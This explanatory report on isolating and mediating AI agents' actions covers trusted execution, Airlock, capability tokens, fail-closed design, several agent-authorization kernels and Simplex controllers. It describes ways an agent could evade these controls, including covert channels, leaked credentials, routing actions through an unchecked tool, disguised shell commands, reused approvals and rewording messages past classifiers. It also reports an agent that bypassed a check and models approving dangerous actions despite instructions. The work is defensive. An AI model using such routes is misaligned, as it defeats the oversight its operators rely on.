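Programs with separate memory may still share parts of the processor, such as the cache, which holds a small amount of recently used data. Data in the cache is faster to reach, so the time one program takes can depend on what another has just done. A side channel leaks information unintentionally through effects like this. In a covert channel, two programs use such effects deliberately to pass information.

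Side channels and covert channels can both undermine a core without altering it. If a side channel reveals a key, an agent can use that key elsewhere and bypass the core's check. An agent could also use a covert channel to pass secrets to a cooperating program on the same machine, even if the core checks every official route.

Manufacturers leave part of this problem to software developers. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to research on tracing how Intel's confidential virtual machines use memory. AMD considers all the techniques known behavior outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and recommends practices such as writing code whose running time does not depend on secret data. This approach is feasible for the few routines that handle keys, but much harder for a whole agent and the documents it reads. Moving the core to a separate chip removes most of the shared parts, though the agent can still observe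 how long the core takes to answer.

### Attestation

Suppose the company's permission checker runs in a confidential virtual machine at a cloud provider. Before sending it the keys to its servers, the company wants to know that it is dealing with the checker it reviewed and not an altered copy. Attestation provides signed evidence of this:

1. When the virtual machine starts, trusted firmware computes a hash of its initial contents, including the kernel and its settings. This hash is the measurement.
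2. The company sends a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The firmware writes a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the version numbers of the platform's own trusted software. The report usually also includes a value meant to tie it to the current connection.
4. The platform signs the report with a protected key, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine processor.
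5. The company checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. It compares the measurement with that of the version it reviewed, and rejects trusted software with known flaws.
6. If everything matches, the company sends the keys over an encrypted connection.

In Intel's TDX, a separate protected program signs the report. Swidowski and colleagues point out that Intel helps customers verify that a report came from a genuine Intel platform, but customers have to decide whether the measured software is acceptable. A matching hash is of little use if nobody has reviewed the code behind it. Customers also need a new expected hash for every version of the code.

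Attestation cannot show that the code is free of bugs or that nobody has taken control of it since it started. It may also fail to show which machine the client is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client could verify a genuine server but end up sending its data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected products including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

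### Limits of trusted execution environments

Research in 2025 and 2026 found some weaknesses that attackers can exploit with physical access and others that require only control of the host's software. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that someone with physical access to a server could expose data that the processor's memory encryption was meant to protect. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), says such attacks remain outside the scope of Intel's protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. Customers therefore have to rely on the provider to guard the building and vet its staff. Designers don't always take this into account. *EnclaveX* assumes an attacker who can physically probe memory, although Intel and AMD don't promise protection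 against that.

Google reviewed the software behind TDX with Intel's help in 2025. Swidowski and colleagues found one flaw that would let the host take full control of a confidential virtual machine and four that could leak memory from the TDX module, the trusted software that protects these machines. Intel fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. Like other trusted computing bases, the software has grown, and the version they reviewed was nearly 35,000 lines longer than the original, mainly to support new features such as moving a running virtual machine between servers.

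*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported two attacks that expose data in AMD's confidential virtual machines. Mior also lets the host change memory and forge attestation reports. A forged report is particularly damaging because it could lead the company to send its keys to a false core. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) identifies a more general weakness: manufacturers' documentation describes the protections of confidential virtual machines but gives no formal guarantees. The paper builds a mathematical model to check those protections.

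These findings mostly undermine the promise that a company need not trust its cloud provider. They matter less if the provider is honest and the agent is the adversary, since an agent inside a virtual machine cannot touch the hardware and does not control the host. But if the agent escapes onto the host, it can try any attack that host software can carry out.

### Airlock: a separate confidential machine for the core

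Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock to keep its rules in force even if the agent takes over its own machine's kernel and the host helps it. Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines on an Arm processor, one for the agent and its tools and one for the supervisor, the program that enforces the rules. They chose this design over two simpler ones. In an ordinary sandbox, host software separates the agent from the supervisor, so an agent that breaks into the host can reach the supervisor. Putting both in one confidential virtual machine keeps the host out but leaves the supervisor exposed to the agent.

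The agent's machine can use the network and disk storage only through two simulated devices, a network socket and a file system, which the supervisor's machine operates. The two machines exchange data through a block of memory that only they can access.

To set up the shared memory, each machine gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other by its measurement. The firmware checks that the policies agree and that the measurements are correct. It then opens the shared memory to both machines and removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host. Neither the machines nor the host can change these policies afterwards. The firmware also notifies each machine when the other has sent data, so the host does not handle these signals.

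When the agent opens a connection, the supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request against the user's rules, then makes the connection itself. The agent has only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests to approved destinations. If the agent found another way onto the network, it would still lack the real credentials. A second checker allows or refuses each request to the file system.

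A log records file operations and connections and sends its entries to an outside ledger that only accepts additions. A new encrypted web connection cannot open until the ledger has recorded it. Other entries reach the ledger within seconds, so an attacker that took over the supervisor's machine could erase only the last few seconds of them. Anything logged after the takeover would be unreliable.

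No commercial processor with the necessary Arm feature was available, so the researchers measured speed on a small development board that imitates the feature in software. They ran the agent OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each, and compared Airlock with a setup in which the agent and supervisor share one confidential virtual machine.

| Measurement | One shared machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
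| Whole task, without the log | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Whole task, with the log | 85.7 s | 95.0 s | +11% |
| Local processing per task, without the log | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs | −12% |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs | +118% |

The overall slowdown is modest because the agent spends over 70% of its time waiting for the model. A faster model would make the delay more noticeable. Bulk transfers between the two machines ran 51–70% slower than between programs on a single machine. Most file operations were at most 14% slower, but small writes that had to reach the disk immediately took 2.5 times as long. The comparison leaves out the overhead of the confidential virtual machine itself, since the baseline used one too. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct. They expect real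 hardware to be faster.

Airlock's trusted computing base is larger than the paper's stated aim of a "small trusted computing base" suggests. It includes the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, which runs a full Linux kernel. The agent can reach that kernel only through the two devices, so many Linux flaws should be out of its reach. But by default, the kernel handles the socket data the agent sends, and a flaw in that handling could be serious. Airlock also adds about 12,600 lines of new code, some of it in the untrusted part. Anthropic's experience suggests that new code of this kind deserves the most suspicion.

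The researchers list several things that Airlock does not guarantee:

- It does not keep the agent running if the host withholds processor time.
- It does not withstand physical attacks or flaws in the processor and its firmware.
- It does not close every covert or timing channel, including some between the agent and the host.
- It does not record everything the agent computes, only the operations that pass through the supervisor's machine.
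- It does not protect files on disk without an additional storage system.
- It does not judge whether a permitted action is well intended, or prevent misuse of an approved service.

The last exclusion covers the kind of failure Anthropic found in Cowork. Airlock checks each connection's destination and request type, so an upload that uses an attacker's key to reach an approved service might still get through.

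## How is every consequential action made to pass through the core?

A barrier that stops the agent from changing the core doesn't force the agent to consult the core before acting. If the company in the cloud example leaves a working key for the cloud provider in a settings file on the agent's machine, the agent can delete the database without sending the core a request.

For complete mediation, the company has to remove every way of affecting its servers except the one that runs through the core.

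### Optional and unavoidable checks

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes several products that rely on the agent's own software to call the check. With Galileo Agent Control, a developer marks functions in the agent's program, and the software checks each call to a marked function against a policy. Unmarked functions run unchecked. Galileo's launch material describes an agent that got around a check by performing the action through a different tool.

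Microsoft's Authorization Fabric, described in a community blog post, moves authorization decisions to a separate service. The agent cannot alter that service, but the agent's software still has to send each request and follow the decision. The guidance warns against leaving any tool reachable without such a request, so builders are responsible for closing the other routes. The distinction Dobrin and Chmiel draw is sound, although they develop a rival system.

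Telling the model to ask first is an even weaker arrangement. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three models a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 cases five times. Jing reports that they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations. This overstates how often they ignored the instruction, because Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, on the grounds that an agent working alone could approve its own request. The five answers to a case also agreed only 49–71% of the time, depending on the model, even with settings meant to make answers repeatable.

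### Closing the other routes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) shows how to put the check on the only route an agent can use to act in Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across a group of machines. Changes to a Kubernetes system go through a control interface called the API server. In Narasimha's design, network rules let the agent reach only a name lookup service, the model provider and a gateway, so it cannot reach the API server directly. Behind the gateway are tool servers, small programs that each hold the credentials for one kind of work.

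To restart a program, the agent therefore has to send a request to the gateway. The gateway checks the details of the request as well as the tool's name, because the same tool can do very different things. Changing the number of running copies of a program from three to five is routine, but changing it to zero shuts the program down.

The API server then applies its own rules, which forbid the agent from deleting a program or reducing it to zero copies. These rules would still apply if the agent stole a credential and bypassed the gateway. However, the paper's sample rule covers only accounts in the agents' area of the system, and the tool servers run under accounts in another, so the rule would miss a bad request that a misconfigured gateway passed to a tool server. Narasimha's list of components includes rules for both kinds of account, so a company that copied the sample would need to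 extend it.

The network rules also leave two small openings. The agent has to send text to the model provider, and it is allowed to look up any domain name. The name in a lookup can itself carry a little data to whoever runs that domain. Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks or speed.

Jing's experiments give some idea of how much closing the other routes helps. Jing built a gate that checks an agent's commands on a Windows computer and tested it with 117 disguised dangerous commands. Some used abbreviated file names, for example, and others deleted a file through a Python script instead of the usual command.

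| Protection | Disguised commands that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% |
| Full gate, with structured requests and logging | 30.8% |
| Full gate plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The gate has to infer a command's effect from its text, whereas the sandbox acts on the file operation itself, regardless of the command's wording. The final figure comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. When Jing ran commands against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it took effect. This rate was similar to the model's, although the results for individual commands often differed. One of the five deleted a file on another disk volume, because the sandbox blocked deletions outside the workspace only on the workspace's own volume.

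### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent finds that web-3, one of the shop's servers, has stopped responding. With the core on the only route, a restart works like this:

1. **The model proposes an action.** It produces a structured request with the operation "restart", the server "web-3" and a reason. The harness sends this to the core.
2. **The core checks the request.** It identifies the agent, looks up the operation and the server in its lists, and works out whether an engineer has to approve. It first puts the request into a standard form, as *Faramesh* (2026) recommends, so that two ways of writing the same action get the same decision.
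3. **The core issues a permission.** This is a signed record, often called a capability token, that allows one restart of web-3 within the next two minutes.
4. **The executor checks the permission.** The executor is the part of the core that holds the provider's key. It verifies the signature and the time limit, confirms that nobody has used the permission before, and marks it as used.
5. **The executor acts.** It sends the restart request to the provider with the real key, which the agent never sees.
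6. **The core records the result.** The log entry includes the request, the decision and the provider's response. The agent learns only whether the restart worked.

The checker must sign its permissions if it and the executor run on separate machines or if the agent carries the permission from one to the other, but not if they are a single program. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the executor accepts only signed permissions, so a model under an attacker's control can propose an action but cannot authorize it.

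Records can also be lost at the last step, when several programs write to the log at once. In Jing's tests, two programs lost 9.66% of the records and eight lost 31.32%, with no warning. A lock that let only one program write at a time stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

### What a permission has to specify

A permission that is too broad or lasts too long gives the agent some of the freedom that the core was meant to remove.

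| Part of the permission | What the agent could do without it |
|---|---|
| Exact action and details | Get approval to restart one server, then delete another |
| Agent and session | Use a permission that the core issued to a different agent |
| Time limit | Save the permission for a moment when the core would refuse |
| Single use | Rent ten servers after getting approval for one |
| Conditions at the time of the check | Act after the facts behind the decision have changed |
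| Signature | Write its own permission |

Xiang (2026), in *Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture*, uses permissions that last 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the risk. Xiang's example allows one payment of up to 500 within 120 seconds, and only while the system remains in the state that the core checked. *Insuring Every Action* similarly includes a hash of the facts behind the decision in each permission, and the executor refuses to act if those facts have changed. This would help if the core approved deleting an unused disk and the shop then began storing orders on it.

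Jing's tests showed how exact a permission has to be. The first version of the gate tied approval to a description of the action, so an agent could get a harmless script approved, replace its contents and run it. In a live test of seven such attacks, two deleted the target file. Jing then tied the approval to a hash of the exact file, and none of the seven ran. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. This rose to 100% once each approval worked only once. Jing's tests found four defects in all, none of which design reviews had caught.

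The core may also need to check where the details of a request came from. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that can reject a payment, even one the user asked for, if the recipient's account number came from a document the agent read. The system also makes the agent declare its purpose and checks it against a list of permitted purposes. The model writes the declaration, so the system doesn't treat it as proof of good intentions.

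A valid permission can still allow too much. If the company's policy limits spending to $500 a day but the permission reads only "may rent servers", an executor that relies on the permission will not enforce the limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that verifying a credential does not restore restrictions lost in an earlier step. Someone therefore has to check that each limit in the policy reaches the executor, even if every component works correctly on its own.

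### Failing closed

For a single request, failing closed means only a clear, valid "yes" allows the action. The executor refuses if the checker is unreachable, returns an error, or sends an answer the executor cannot read or verify. It also refuses if the request needs a person's approval and nobody answers in time. In Narasimha's design, a setting makes the API server reject a change if it cannot evaluate the applicable rule.

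The same principle covers cases that the policy's author forgot. Narasimha's sample policy lets an agent restart programs in production with approval, but it has no rule for restarting them in development, where a separate table would let the agent act freely. Because the policy refuses whatever it doesn't mention, it wrongly refuses those restarts, and somebody will probably notice and fix the omission. A policy that allowed whatever it didn't mention would instead wrongly allow actions that its author forgot to forbid.

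For the whole system, failing closed means the agent cannot start unless the core is running, and stops acting if it loses contact with the core. This protects against faulty setups, such as an agent that starts before the network rules are in force. Something outside the agent should enforce this requirement, because an agent that could edit its own startup code could remove the check. Dobrin and Chmiel use the operating system's service manager or Kubernetes to make the agent's operation depend on the core's.

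Both kinds of failing closed need testing. Jing deliberately broke the gate in 32 ways, for example by corrupting the policy file or making the log unwritable, and it failed closed in 87.5% of the tests. The figure once dropped to 81.2%, but only because a code change had stopped one of the faults from taking effect.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

In June 2026, Dobrin and Chmiel, of the company ARYA Labs, published the Unfireable Safety Kernel, an open-source program that authorizes the actions of AI agents. They based it on four properties, none of which they claim to have invented:

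- **Process separation.** The kernel runs as its own process. The agent can send it requests but cannot write to its code, settings or stored data.
- **A check on the only route.** Every consequential action passes the kernel before it takes effect, and the agent has no other way to perform it.
- **Failing closed.** This applies both to single requests and to the whole system.
- **Signed outside evidence.** Every allowed action creates a log entry that people outside the system can verify.

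An action must pass four checkpoints, any of which can block it. The first, in the web server in front of the application, catches requests that would otherwise bypass the application's own checks. The second and main checkpoint, inside the application, checks every request to a protected function. The third runs when the application calls a tool. The fourth, in the client software that contacts the kernel, refuses requests when the kernel has stopped responding properly.

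A build check rejects any installation that lacks one of the four checkpoints, and a background program looks for allowed actions that skipped one. These measures can confirm that the checkpoints exist, but not that every other route is closed. An installation with all four could still have a provider key in a settings file. Whether the kernel is on the only route therefore depends on whoever sets up the network and the credentials.

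The four checkpoints also share a weakness, because they rely on the same kernel. An attacker who took over the kernel could make it approve everything and get past all four. The log should expose this. The kernel signs each entry with its own key, and a separate operator key, which the kernel does not hold, signs the chain of entries. Outsiders can work out from the policy and the request what the decision should have been, then compare it with what the kernel signed. However, this check finds the problem only afterwards, and the log does not stop an operator from signing a harmful policy.

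#### The machine-checked part

Dobrin and Chmiel proved that one function in the client software's circuit breaker is correct. The breaker stops sending requests after repeated failures. When it is closed, requests go through normally. When it is open, it refuses all requests until a cooling-off period ends. When it is half-open, it lets one test request through to see whether the kernel has recovered.

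The function takes three inputs: the breaker's state, whether the cooling-off period is over, and whether a test request is already in progress. Kani, a tool that checks code against every possible input, confirmed that the function never permits a request during the cooling-off period or a second test request while one is in progress.

The proof covers all 12 possible combinations of inputs (3 × 2 × 2), and an ordinary test in the kernel's code also covers them. The proof shows when the client may contact the kernel, but not that the kernel applies its rules correctly. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that they tested the policy, signature and log code but did not prove it correct. They also argue that an agent can reach any control inside its own process, so the proof gives little assurance if the client software runs in that process.

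They proved a broader statement about a mathematical model of the checkpoints:

(gate passes ∧ gate set to fail closed) ⇒ (kernel allowed the action ∧ no connection error)

If a checkpoint set to fail closed lets an action through, the kernel must have approved it over a working connection. The setting matters because the model also contains a configuration that fails open.

#### Tests against attack

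The kernel was originally built to control a "world model" that modifies its own components as it runs. Dobrin and Chmiel tested it on a copy of the production system, using eight types of attack, including forged approvals, reused approvals and substituted keys. They also built an adversary that repeatedly tried to rewrite the safety-critical core while making harmless changes to other parts. The core here included the policy, the kernel and the self-modification code.

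| Test | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision function alone | 100 | No bypass |
| Clean virtual machine | 102 | No bypass |
| Full application with the compiled kernel | 6,038 | No bypass; 3,015 forgeries refused |
| Self-modifications aimed at the core | 704 | All refused |
| Harmless self-modifications | 296 | All allowed |
| Self-modifications with the kill switch on | 300 | All refused, including 91 harmless ones |

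The first three rows total 6,240 authorization attempts without a bypass, and the next two total 1,000 self-modifications. The harmless changes matter because a kernel that refused everything would also have blocked every attack.

The developers designed and ran these tests themselves, so the results show only that the kernel resists the attacks they thought of. No outside team had yet attacked a live installation. Other researchers can repeat the proofs and many of the simpler tests with the public code, but not the containment run, which used a larger private system. The developers also assumed that an adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the program that stores the policy.

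The number of attempts adds less evidence than it seems to, because all 704 refusals gave the same reason, that changes to the core need the operator's signed consent. Once a fixed rule has refused several such requests, hundreds more add little unless they differ in a way that could make the rule fail. The run also recorded only the kernel's decisions, and Dobrin and Chmiel did not confirm that the changes it authorized were saved.

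A large test can miss errors, as happened earlier when Dobrin and Chmiel rewrote the kernel from Python to Rust. On 1,000 test requests, the two versions' output differed only in four fields, such as the time, where differences were expected. After the new version went into use, a daily comparison found nine differences that the routine tests had missed, including some in the decisions themselves.

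#### Speed, and the claim to be unique

The Rust kernel returned 99% of its answers within 496.9 milliseconds when handling 20 requests at a time, compared with 920.0 milliseconds for the Python version on the same hardware. On the production machine, the Rust version returned 99% of its answers within 10 milliseconds, but the paper doesn't give the load for that test, so it is unclear how the two results relate. The Rust version's performance got worse in a brief test with 100 requests at a time, and the developers have not yet measured it under sustained heavy use.

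Dobrin and Chmiel write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the only shipped system with all four properties and a machine-checked function that fails closed. They base this on a comparison with five alternatives they chose. They leave out *Faramesh*, which five months earlier had described an authorization boundary that agents cannot bypass. The claim also applies only to the full combination, since several of the designs already described put a check outside the agent and on its only route to consequential actions.

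### Arbiter-K

*From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Arbiter-K, which treats everything the model produces as a proposal. Its kernel converts each proposal into an instruction from a fixed set and tracks where the data in it came from. Data from outside sources, private data and the model's own output all start out "tainted", as does anything derived from them. Tainted data cannot reach a high-stakes instruction, such as a database command, until a person or a fixed check has cleared it. Because the model's output is always tainted, the protection depends heavily on the quality of those checks.

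The researchers tested Arbiter-K by replaying 1,914 dangerous steps from successful attacks on agents, each up to the moment of harm. Adding Arbiter-K to the agents' built-in rules raised the share of steps blocked from 6.2% to 93.0% on OpenClaw and from 1.4% to 94.2% on Nanobot. Most of the failures involved actions such as fetching a web page or reading a file, which the rules often did not recognise as dangerous. Better mediation would not have helped, because the kernel had a chance to check these actions and allowed them.

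Arbiter-K also blocked some harmless steps. OpenClaw allowed 290 of 312 harmless steps on its own and 277 with Arbiter-K. According to the paper's text, Arbiter-K's rules blocked 2 of 194 harmless steps on Nanobot, but the percentages in its table imply about 11.

Replaying old attacks makes comparisons fair, but attackers can't adapt to the new defense. The test also gives little evidence that tracking how steps relate to each other helps, since rules that look at one instruction at a time blocked 93.0% on their own. The prototype has 28,914 lines of Python, far more than a reviewer could check completely. The part that interprets shell commands recognised all 36 in the attack records, but Jing's disguised commands suggest that a determined attacker could find commands it would miss.

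### Policy-Execution-Authorization

Xiang's design, called Policy-Execution-Authorization, splits the system into three layers. The policy layer contains the model and proposes actions, the authorization layer decides on them and issues permissions, and the execution layer carries out only actions with a valid permission. (The name is slightly confusing, since the "policy" layer is the untrusted part.)

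A fixed table lists the capabilities each type of request may use. Each capability combines a resource, an operation and a scope, such as reading a file that belongs to the user. With five resources, five operations and four scopes, there are at most 100 combinations, few enough for a person to review. A request to summarise e-mail could not obtain permission to make a payment, whatever reasons the model gave.

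Xiang offers a theorem that every executed action has a valid permission. It assumes that the attacker does not know the signing key, that the cryptography is secure, and that the execution layer has no other way to carry out an action. The last assumption contains most of what the theorem is meant to establish. The theorem is still useful as a list of what engineers have to get right, but it does not show whether a particular system meets those conditions.

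Xiang also ran 10,000 attacks and found no bypass, which the paper treats as evidence for the assumption. But the prototype acted in a mock environment containing only the routes its author built, so the tests could not reveal a forgotten key or an open network connection in a real company.

The two designs differ in how much information the core returns to the model when it refuses an action. Xiang's core returns only a status code and keeps the log hidden, so that the model cannot probe for the limits of the rules. The core designed by Wen and colleagues returns an explanation, typically 250 to 300 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so that the agent can change its plan without starting again.

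How much the core should reveal about a refusal depends on the kind of check. The core can safely tell the cloud agent that it has reached the $500 limit, because knowing the limit doesn't help the agent get past it. It should reveal less about why a classifier flagged a message, since the agent could use the explanation to reword the message until it passed.

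## How does a protected core work in a vehicle or robot run by a learned controller?

In a vehicle or robot, the core needs a safe fallback, a simple controller that can take over and keep the machine out of danger. Blocking an agent's request to delete a database is usually safe because nothing happens, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving even if the core blocks a command. The core also has to switch to the fallback early enough for it to work.

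The untrusted part is a learned controller, typically a neural network whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules. Many times a second, it turns sensor readings into commands for the motors, steering or brakes. It may drive very well, but nobody can check it completely, and road tests don't make up for that. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers. Any change to the code would invalidate the result.

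### The Simplex architecture

The usual design for such machines is Simplex, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- **The high-performance controller** normally runs the machine. It can be as complex as its designers like, and nobody has to verify it.
- **The safety controller** is simple enough to verify and does only what is needed to keep the machine safe.
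- **The decision module** chooses which controller's commands reach the machine.

Simplex began as a way to upgrade factory software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes plants that kept outdated programs because one faulty change could halt production. Running the program on several computers and taking a majority vote didn't help. Upgrading a minority of the computers had no effect because the others outvoted them, and a bug in an upgrade to the majority would bring down the system. With Simplex, engineers could try a new controller on the running machine while a trusted one stood by. In demonstrations, audiences inserted bugs into software that balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. The paper reports that these changes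 could improve the control but not degrade it.

Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, without adding or changing any items, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The system always sorts correctly, and it is fast whenever the fast program works.

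A steering or braking command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. The decision module only has to determine whether the safety controller could still bring the machine back to safety after the command takes effect. If that is uncertain, the module rejects the command. Otherwise, Sha writes, the module allows it, even though it may not be the right one.

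This makes the timing of the switch critical. A car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety rule, and recoverable if the safety controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely from there. The decision module has to switch before the machine leaves the recoverable states, which may be long before any problem is visible.

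Aircraft use the same idea. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. A fallback can be even simpler. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which uses a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre to stop fighter aircraft from flying into the ground.

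The safety controller and the decision module form the protected core, and they need the same protection as any other core. Sha and his colleagues put a safety unit between the new software and the machine's devices, gave the new software its own memory, and proposed giving the safety unit higher priority for processor time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the guarantee holds only if both parts of the core run in every control cycle. For stronger isolation, engineers can move the core to a separate chip, as *S3A* (2012) describes. The decision module in that design also monitors the main computer for signs of malware, so it can switch to the safety controller before an infected controller sends a dangerous command.

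### When does the car have to brake?

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the safety controller can only brake. Every *T* seconds, the decision module checks whether the learned controller can safely keep control until the next check. Let *v* be the car's speed, *a* the greatest acceleration its engine can produce and *b* the deceleration its brakes are guaranteed to produce.

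1. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates as hard as possible until the next check. The car covers vT + aT²/2 in that time and reaches a speed of v + aT.
2. The safety controller then brakes. A car braking from speed *u* needs u²/(2b) to stop, so this car needs (v + aT)²/(2b).
3. The learned controller may keep control only if the gap is at least the sum of the two distances:

gap ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

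If the gap passes this test, the car will still have room to stop at the next check, whatever the learned controller does in the meantime. If the gap fails, the safety controller brakes at once, and the car has room to stop because the previous check ensured it. This holds at every check, so a car that passes the first test never hits the obstacle.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a check every 0.1 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s². It can travel 2.0 m before the next check and then needs another 34.3 m to stop, so the learned controller must give up control at a gap of about 36.4 m. If the car can guarantee only 4 m/s² of braking, that distance rises to about 53.5 m.

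| Speed | Smallest gap with braking of 6 m/s² | Smallest gap with braking of 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 9.9 m | 14.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 36.4 m | 53.5 m |
| 30 m/s | 79.5 m | 117.8 m |

The designer must choose *b* for the worst road the car will meet. If that is a wet road with braking of 4 m/s², the core will intervene 17 m earlier than necessary on a dry road where the car can brake at 6 m/s². The lower value also reduces the top speed the rule allows. With a sensor range of 40 m, the limit falls from about 21.0 m/s to 17.2 m/s. Checking every half second instead of every tenth would increase the distance at which the core intervenes from 36.4 m to 48.9 m.

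The rule assumes that the obstacle stays still, the car drives straight, the brakes work immediately and the measurements of speed and distance are exact. Each assumption can be wrong. If the car coasts for 0.3 seconds before the brakes respond, it needs another 6 m to stop. An oncoming car needs room to stop too, so the rule would have to include its speed and braking.

For most machines, no short formula describes the recoverable states. A designer can calculate a cautious approximation in advance, or the core can work out while the machine is running whether the machine could still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes systems that check a proposed sequence of commands at runtime and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long. These methods trade computing time against caution. How quickly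 the machine recovers may also matter. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing ways of designing backup controllers because they set no deadline for bringing the machine back on course.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex system for neural networks and tests it on two machines. The system runs on a single chip, which a small hypervisor called CLARE divides into two virtual machines, or domains. The "rich" domain runs Linux and the neural network, and the researchers treat everything in it as untrustworthy. The "safe" domain runs the safety controller and the monitor, which acts as the decision module. The safe domain also controls the motors, so the neural network's commands can reach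 them only through it.

| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep a pole balanced upright | Drive along a corridor without a collision |
| Software in the safe domain | A small real-time operating system | A stripped-down version of Linux |
| Processor cores, rich / safe | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Control period | 4 ms | 100 ms |
| What triggers the core | The pole is close to being unrecoverable, or the network's output is late | An obstacle is too close |
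| Fallback | A simple linear controller | Speed limits, then a stop |

#### The pendulum

The pendulum's state consists of four numbers: the angles of the pole and its supporting arm, and their rates of change. The monitor combines them into an instability index, xᵀPx, where *x* is the list of four numbers and *P* is a fixed table of weights. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the states from which the safety controller is expected to recover. When it reaches 1, the safety controller takes over. The neural network gets control back only when the index falls below 0.1, because a single threshold could make control switch back and forth between the two.

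The researchers pushed the pendulum hard enough that the neural network was losing control of it. The monitor switched control to the safety controller, which steadied the pole. Then the network took over again.

Calculating the index took less than 0.4 microseconds in each of 10,000 measurements. The full trip to the neural network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest trip finished only 0.02 milliseconds before the 4-millisecond deadline, so a slightly larger network or a busier Linux system might miss it. The core is designed to switch away from the network when its output is late, so missed deadlines would reduce the time the network spends in control.

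Unlike the car's rule, the monitor checks only the pendulum's present state and doesn't predict where the next command could take it. One bad command could move the pendulum from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left out the prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable states was already cautious. They never saw the problem in their experiments. They also tested the estimate by simulating points along its edge while varying the pendulum's properties by 5%, and found no unrecoverable states inside it. This is good evidence for a laboratory pendulum, but not a guarantee.

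#### The rover

The rover's camera belongs to the rich domain, and its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, belongs to the safe domain. The safe domain reduces up to 300,000 LiDAR points to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side, and compares them with three safety zones. In the outermost zone it limits the rover to 1.5 m/s, and in the next to 1 m/s. In the innermost zone it stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. The researchers set the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

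They tested the rover in four situations:

- **Normal driving.** The rover completed a course of about 20 m with two turns, and the core never had to stop it.
- **Driving at a wall.** They replaced the network's output with a constant speed close to the rover's maximum of about 3 m/s. The zones slowed the rover in time to avoid a collision.
- **A sudden obstacle.** Someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover. The core ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond period.
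- **A simulated attack.** They doubled the speeds that the network requested. The rover weaved more and the core limited its speed several times, but it finished the course without a stop.

The core also met its 100-millisecond deadline in 3,000 measurements, and more than 99% of message round trips between the domains took 10 microseconds or less.

The size of the zones at the rover's sides depends on a speed limit inside the neural network, which the core is not supposed to trust. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. The researchers made them smaller, reasoning that the network cannot request more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack doubled that limit. The rover got through that run safely, but the safe domain should enforce any speed limit that the side zones depend on.

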